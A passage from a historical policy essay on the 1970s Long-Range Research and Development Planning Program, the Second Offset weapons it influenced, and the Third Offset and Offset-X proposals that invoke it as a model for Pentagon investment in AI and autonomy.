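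Successful flights in 1977 persuaded Perry to skip the usual prototype stage and build an operational aircraft within four years. Brown agreed that technology, not funding, should set the pace, and his 1981 report describes a roughly tenfold increase in investment in stealth. Perry chaired a review panel that met every two months, but he made the decisions himself, without a vote. He told the program's manager to report any bureaucratic delays, and he dealt with them personally. After a few interventions, there were far fewer delays. Lockheed delivered the first F-117 in 1981, and the Air Force had 59 by 1990.

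Personal attention explains only part of the difference between the F-117 and Assault Breaker. The F-117 belonged to one service and did a job that no existing aircraft could do well, and Perry could commit the Pentagon to buying it while he was still in office. Assault Breaker required two services to change how they fought, and its final test came almost two years after Perry and Brown had left.

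### How much did the planning program cause?

Robert Work, deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, has said that the planning program led directly to Assault Breaker. The best evidence for this comes from Van Atta and colleagues, who report that Moore received briefings on the DARPA-sponsored studies before he drew up his proposal. The program's technology panel had already called for a "unified approach" to finding targets, delivering weapons and guiding them. Fred Wikner, who had proposed the program, produced one of the first plans for combining the elements in Braddock's list. Wohlstetter, Hicks and others spread the ideas through the Pentagon.

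That history has a built-in slant, however, because DARPA commissioned it to describe DARPA's role, and it relies partly on interviews with Lukasik, Currie, Heilmeier, Moore and Perry, given about 25 years after the events. It shows that the planning program influenced Assault Breaker but leaves open whether Assault Breaker would have happened without it.

Something like it probably would have. The Army and the Air Force were each developing anti-tank submunitions, and the Army had its own helicopter-mounted radar for finding distant vehicles. Officers were also drawing similar conclusions from the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. General William DePuy, who led the Army's new training and doctrine command, wrote in 1974, "What can be seen, can be hit. What can be hit can be killed." Perry gave Congress a very similar formula four years later. DePuy's successor, General Donn Starry, toured Israel's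 battlefields in 1977 and came back wanting sensors and missiles that could reach the Soviet follow-on forces.

The planning program contributed even less to other parts of the Second Offset. The F-117 came from Myers's suggestion. In April 1973, four months before the planning program's technology panel first met, the Pentagon put the Air Force in charge of what became GPS. Laser-guided bombs had already been used in Vietnam.

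Rising budgets also mattered. Brown noted that his 1981 budget was the sixth in a row to rise faster than inflation, so the increases had begun before he took office. Much larger increases under President Reagan paid for many of the weapons that reached the forces in the 1980s. The planning program contributed most clearly to a demonstration, but the services did not buy the joined system that was its central idea.

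### Evidence that it worked

The strategy was meant to deter the Soviet Union, so its success depended partly on what Soviet commanders believed about it. In March 1982 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, published a book describing an emerging "reconnaissance-strike complex," a network of sensors and long-range weapons much like Assault Breaker. According to Tomes, Ogarkov recommended a pause in Soviet weapons purchases because he thought Western modernization was canceling out the Soviet advantage in numbers. Soviet forces also tested ways to defeat such weapons during training.

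If the successful test was in December 1982, it cannot have prompted Ogarkov's book. He could have learned about the project from congressional testimony, which had described its aims for years. Either way, he was reacting to a system that NATO did not have. His reaction supports the claim that the strategy worried Soviet leaders, but it cannot show that they would otherwise have attacked.

The first large combat test came in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. F-117s struck targets protected by heavy Soviet-made air defenses of the kind that had caused so much trouble in Vietnam and in 1973. Two test versions of JSTARS flew 49 missions. Their radar detected a column of 80 Iraqi vehicles near the town of Khafji, and aircraft stopped it. The Army fired 32 ATACMS missiles at targets such as air-defense sites and bridges. In *Foreign Affairs* that year, Perry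 put the coalition's advantage in combat losses at 1,000 to 1.

In a 1997 speech, printed that year in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Perry on Precision Strike*, Perry acknowledged that the offset strategy had never been tested, even in the Gulf War, because the Iraqi and coalition forces were about equal in number. He argued that technology built to offset a larger army had allowed the coalition to dominate one of similar size. But more than 90 percent of the bombs dropped in the war were unguided. Despite a huge number of flights, aircraft also failed to find and destroy Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, the kind of elusive target that Assault Breaker's successors were supposed to hit.

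The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a skeptical review of the air campaign in 1997. It found that the F-117 had hit its targets with between 41 and 60 percent of its bombs, compared with the 80 percent the Pentagon had reported. It also found that the evidence did not support claims that one guided bomb could destroy one target. On average, aircraft had dropped 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target that analysts judged destroyed.

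In his speech, Perry had answered an earlier report from the same office. He complained that the report compared the number and price of bombs instead of the number of targets destroyed, and that it ignored the lower risk to aircrews and civilians. These are fair points about the value of guided bombs, but they do not support the claim of one bomb per target.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle challenged the explanation for the low losses in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), arguing that they came from the combination of advanced technology and a large difference in skill. Iraqi units dug poor defensive positions and often failed to post guards who could warn of an attack, and the coalition's weapons let its crews take full advantage of these mistakes. US Marines with older tanks also suffered few losses, which is hard to explain if the newest equipment was decisive. When analysts replayed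 one of the main tank battles in a computer simulation and corrected the Iraqi errors, American losses rose sharply.

Van Atta and colleagues agree that training and leadership explain much of the victory, but doubt that these can account for a ratio as extreme as 1,000 to 1. Biddle also thought skill alone was not enough, but he objected to treating the ratio as a measure of what the technology could do against any opponent. In *Military Innovation and the American Revolution in Military Affairs*, Tomes (2004) quotes Biddle's warning that the idea of a military revolution had become a basis for policy before scholars could examine the evidence for it. If Biddle is right, the same weapons would have given NATO a much smaller advantage over Soviet units that dug in properly and kept watch.

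## The program as a model for AI investment, 2014–2026

On November 15, 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a new Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, reusing the name of the 1970s study. According to FitzGerald, Hagel had mentioned the idea in Newport earlier that year. The program became part of a larger Defense Innovation Initiative under his deputy, Robert Work. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) lists the fields in which Hagel hoped for breakthroughs: robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. He admitted that the Pentagon could no longer control the development of new technologies "the way we once did."

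Hagel cited history as a reason for confidence. His speech, quoted in DeBiase's *The 1970s and Early 1980s* (2017), credited Harold Brown and William Perry with "establishing" the original program, which had ended in 1975, two years before either man took office. The mistake makes the link between the study and the weapons seem much closer than it was, as if a defense secretary had ordered the study and then built the weapons it recommended. DeBiase, who was looking for lessons for the Army, found that it had also begun changing its doctrine and equipment before Brown and Perry arrived.

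### How Work used the history

Hagel's initiative became known as the Third Offset. The fullest account is *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), which RAND researchers wrote for the Pentagon's Joint History Office. It reports that Work took the idea of an "offset" from a recorded talk by Paul Kaminski, who had worked on stealth as an assistant to Perry. Work then met Kaminski and Perry and decided to revive the planning program, which he considered a driving force behind the Second Offset.

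Work's problem was that China and Russia had caught up with the United States in Second Offset weapons. Their accurate long-range missiles could now threaten the ports, air bases and aircraft carriers that American forces would need in a war far from home. The lead that the 1970s technology panel had counted on lasted for decades, but Work thought it was nearly over.

Greg Grant, one of Work's aides, told the RAND researchers that Work had drawn three lessons from the Second Offset: change had to come from the top, address specific military problems, and start with small successes that would gradually win over the armed services. The F-117 doesn't fit the third lesson well, since Perry rushed it into service.

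Stephanie O'Sullivan, then a senior intelligence official, said the "myth" of the first two offsets helped Work inspire people. Gentile and colleagues say the accuracy of his story was "beside the point." This is reasonable if the aim was to motivate Pentagon staff, but accuracy matters if the story is also evidence about how to invest. They also note that no Soviet invasion ever tested the earlier offsets, so the Third Offset rested on a view of history that nobody can prove.

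### The 2014 plan

Within weeks the new program had a slightly different name, the Long Range Research and Development Plan. The Department of Defense's *Long Range Research and Development Plan (LRRDP) Request for Information* invited companies and universities to send in ideas from December 3, 2014. Officials wanted technologies that could enter formal development within five to ten years and give American forces a significant advantage by about 2030. Each submission could run to ten pages and had to explain how the military would use the technology. The plan had five focus areas:

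- space technology
- undersea technology
- air dominance and strike technology
- air and missile defense technology
- other technology-driven concepts

None of these mentions AI, although a proposal in any of them could have included it. The request described the plan as "loosely modeled" on the 1970s program, and the differences are substantial. The original participants started from particular wars, whereas the 2014 request sorted ideas mainly by where the weapons would operate and did not describe a war. Officials may have used scenarios later, but later work on the plan is secret, so Gentile and colleagues leave it out of their history.

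This also makes it hard to say how much the plan influenced Work's eventual focus on AI. Gentile and colleagues give more credit to a Defense Science Board study of autonomy, the ability of machines to act without step-by-step human control. They write that the study convinced Work that autonomy would be a key part of any new offset. But by January 2014 Work had already co-written a report called *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. The board published its study in June 2016, so it probably strengthened a view he already held.

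Work came to describe his goal as human–machine teaming. *Man, the Machine, and War*, by Adam Elkus in War on the Rocks, explains Work's comparison to "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. The computer searches huge numbers of possible moves, and the person judges the results. In battle, AI would similarly sort sensor data and suggest responses, and commanders would decide what to do.

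### What the Third Offset changed

Work created a panel of senior officials to push the initiative through the Pentagon, supported by a group of their deputies called the Breakfast Club. He also paid for more wargames and required the players to share their findings. In April 2017 he announced Project Maven, which used AI to process drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State.

Two other offices grew during the same period. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Ashton Carter had founded in 2012, found new uses for existing weapons, such as turning an anti-aircraft missile into one that could sink ships. Its budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. The Defense Innovation Unit, which Carter proposed in 2015 after becoming defense secretary, bought technology from companies that did not usually work with the military. Under one $1.5 million contract, engineers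 built small drones that could enter and map a building before special forces went in.

Gentile and colleagues conclude that the short-lived Third Offset did not produce weapons that offset Chinese and Russian strengths. The services resisted it, partly because they feared that paying for new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Robert Work left office in July 2017, and his panel stopped meeting about a year later.

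They nonetheless call the initiative a success because it changed thinking at the Pentagon. The 2018 National Defense Strategy treated China and Russia as competitors and stressed AI, autonomy and cooperation with private companies, all of which Work had promoted. They acknowledge that they cannot show a direct link between Work's efforts and the strategy, and much of their evidence comes from interviews with participants. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and China's military growth would have pushed officials in the same direction anyway.

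### The method its advocates recommend

The lessons that Work and later writers draw from the 1970s amount to a method with five steps:

1. Start from one important military problem.
2. Bring people who write scenarios together with technologists from outside the armed services.
3. Choose a few technologies that would be most useful in combination.
4. Demonstrate that they work together.
5. Find a senior official who will protect the project and make the services adopt it.

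Van Atta and colleagues recommend similar practices, based on DARPA's history. They add two that start earlier: investing in basic technologies and building a community of people who want change. They also recommend working through each strategic challenge in several scenarios.

The failures in their history give some evidence about the last step. In 1978 DARPA and Lockheed began work on Sea Shadow, a ship designed to be hard for radar to detect. Perry ordered the Navy to fund a full-size version, and two years of tests went very well. After Perry left, the Navy's leaders suspected that money for the ship would be taken from a destroyer they wanted more, and they ended the project. In the 1990s the Navy's top officer, Admiral Mike Boorda, supported a missile-carrying vessel called the Arsenal Ship. The Navy canceled it after he died. A senior patron helps, but a project also needs support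 that will outlast the patron's time in office.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit founded in 2021, has applied the offset idea to AI most fully. Its chair is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Work sits on its board. In 2022 it proposed a strategy called Offset-X, which included spreading forces out, teaming people with machines, and updating software faster than an opponent can. In *SCSP’s Defense Panel Releases Interim Panel Report*, Schmidt compared Offset-X to the earlier offsets built on stealth, precision weapons and networks.

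*Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) revised the strategy around sensors, AI and autonomy. The sensors would collect information, AI would interpret it, and large numbers of cheap autonomous machines would act on it. Like Assault Breaker, the proposal depends on making the parts work together.

### Choosing a problem

FitzGerald argued in 2014 that the Pentagon lacked a problem as clear as the one earlier planners had faced. General Martin Dempsey, then the top US military officer, listed seven threats: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, al-Qaeda, international crime and cyberattacks. An answer to one might be useless against another; large, expensive weapons, for example, had done little to defeat terrorist networks. There were also too many promising technologies, from AI to synthetic biology, and no theory of how they fitted together.

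Supporters reply that the Third Offset was meant to solve this problem. An account in Small Wars Journal describes it as Work's effort to focus the Pentagon on rivalry between major powers, above all with China. The 2018 strategy then ranked competition between states above terrorism. By 2025, Lyons and colleagues could open their report with a single fictional war, in which the United States fails to defend Taiwan in 2027.

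FitzGerald's objection is weaker than it was in 2014. The original program was also less unified than the comparison implies, since its scenarios ranged from Norway to Iran, although all served flexible response. A harder problem is that AI has so many uses. A scenario about Taiwan can show planners that they need drones able to find ships in bad weather, but it helps them much less in deciding which general AI research to fund.

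### Working with companies that lead the research

In the 1970s the Pentagon had great influence over American research. FitzGerald notes that outside research spending overtook the Pentagon's in the early 1980s. By 2014 the Pentagon's research budget was $62.9 billion, nearly twice its 1975 level after adjusting for inflation, but the Pentagon had less influence because outside spending had grown much faster.

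Companies with a world market have little reason to design products for one military customer. Some of their employees also object to military work. Google backed away from Project Maven after staff protested against taking part in what they called "the business of war." In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) expected a technology company or carmaker to build a reliable self-driving truck before any defense contractor did, because it stood to earn more. He hoped the Pentagon would spend its research money on things that only a military needs.

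Advocates of Offset-X mostly accept this. Lyons and colleagues advise militaries to stop trying to build most of their technology themselves and to get better at combining what others have built. They want at least 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget set aside as a flexible fund for innovation. The Defense Innovation Unit offers a partial precedent. Under Raj Shah, who took over in 2016, it averaged 60 days from request to contract. It also made the service that wanted a product pay part of the cost, which gave each project the committed buyer that Assault Breaker never had.

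This is a good answer to how to buy AI, but it makes the 1970s program less useful as a guide to funding research. The program's technology panel recommended projects for the Pentagon to pay for. A similar panel today would mostly choose among products that companies designed for other customers. The 1970s panel's complaint that new weapons contained outdated chips is more relevant now than its list of technologies.

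### How long a lead would last

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, warns that the West will not have the obvious and lasting lead in AI that it had in precision weapons. Matt Turpin, a former Pentagon aide, illustrated the change for the RAND researchers with Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. The US government blocked its export to the Soviet Union because Soviet engineers might have learned from its electronics. Such a ban would have been pointless by the mid-2010s because China would have been supplying the parts.

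Lyons and colleagues agree that many innovations no longer give a lasting advantage, but argue that a military can stay ahead by adapting faster. A rival might, for example, need two years to copy a new AI system after developers finish it. If the Pentagon takes five years to field the system, the rival can have it first. If the Pentagon takes six months, its forces have the system for a year and a half before the rival does, and can use that time to prepare the next version.

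The RUSI guide, which staff of the Special Competitive Studies Project helped write, gives a reason to expect Western forces to win such a race. American and British commanders trust junior personnel to solve problems, and their forces suffer less from corruption, censorship and promotion based on loyalty. These habits are harder to copy than software. But Lyons and colleagues also describe American procurement as slow and say that allied militaries are not ready for this kind of war. The United States would therefore still have to develop the ability to adapt quickly, whereas it already led in electronics in the 1970s.

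### Would AI help the right side?

Hasik's main objection was that the Third Offset lacked a theory of victory, an explanation of how its weapons would lead to success in a war. He thought its leaders had paid too little attention to how forces would organize and fight. He also doubted that AI would necessarily make up for China's advantages in numbers and distance.

AI could even help China more than the United States. American forces fighting near China depend on large ports, air bases and aircraft carriers, which would be more vulnerable if both sides had AI that made concentrated targets easier to find and hit. Hasik compares this with HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship Britain launched in 1906. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany some hope of catching up.

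Ylli Bajraktari, a former aide to Work who now runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, rejects the charge that the Third Offset had no theory of victory. In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea 2025), he says the theory was to deter a rival by showing that the United States could find and stop an attacking force before it reached its goal. This explains what the weapons are for, but not why AI would help the United States more than China.

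Hasik himself suggested a distant blockade of China's sea trade, which would use existing weapons and keep American ships farther from Chinese missiles. But a blockade works slowly, and China could occupy Taiwan long before economic damage forced it to negotiate. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether American forces could survive close to China long enough to stop an invasion.

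### The risks of faster decisions

Elkus points out that some people in the 1980s feared that automation in the Second Offset's own surveillance and strike systems would make combat too fast and complicated for people to control. He also describes the "irony of automation," the finding that replacing people to make work easier often creates new problems. AI could add another danger, because if it lets one side strike much faster, both sides have more reason to attack first in a crisis.

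Work proposed keeping people in charge and using machines to help them. More recent proposals give people a smaller role. Bajraktari describes humans as "on the loop," where they supervise a system and can step in, instead of "in the loop," where the system must wait for their approval. Lyons and colleagues want a "largely automated" system that works too fast for any opponent relying on human decisions. They argue that no commander could personally direct a million drones. But a supervisor who has only seconds to step in may have little control. The planning program was meant to give a president more choices in a crisis, and a president needs time to choose among them.

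### Strategic Computing

DARPA had already tried to direct AI research toward military goals. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes its Strategic Computing program, which spent more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Its managers hoped that better chips and computers would support advances in vision, language and reasoning, and eventually general machine intelligence. They disagreed about whether to develop the underlying technology first or let particular uses drive it. Congress wanted concrete goals, so they tied the research to a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing battles. This followed much of the method that advocates now recommend, but the schedule depended on breakthroughs that nobody knew how to make. For instance, a vision system built for driving did not work in a factory. Budget cuts added to the program's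 difficulties, and by 1990 it had dropped its original AI goals, though it did produce useful advances in speech recognition and language processing. Assault Breaker had a better chance because most of its parts already existed or were nearly ready. Companies have since built the kind of general-purpose AI that DARPA wanted, so a new program could start from working systems, but its planners would still be unwise to set a schedule that depends on new discoveries.

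### From finding technologies to using them

The Third Offset left AI work spread across several parts of the Pentagon. The Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office both became permanent, and one of Work's former colleagues traces the Joint AI Center to a briefing by his panel. Replicator, a later program, aimed to supply thousands of cheap autonomous weapons and vehicles. In 2025 Lyons and colleagues were still asking for better coordination, and suggested a Joint Warfare and Innovation Command that would jointly develop ways of fighting, buy new technology and design forces.

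Analysts still find the idea of an offset useful. *War and the Modern Battlefield*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, ends with a discussion of a new offset to deter China. But analysts do not always mention the 1970s planning program. In October 2025, Bajraktari recounted the history of the Second Offset and discussed stealth, guided weapons, satellites and networks, but not the program.

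He also said that the Third Offset had already identified the right technologies, and that a new offset should put them into service quickly and in large numbers rather than search for the next technological revolution. If he is right, the Pentagon has less need for a study like the planning program, whose main purpose was to find promising technologies. The harder job is getting the armed services to buy them and change how they fight, which is where Assault Breaker failed.
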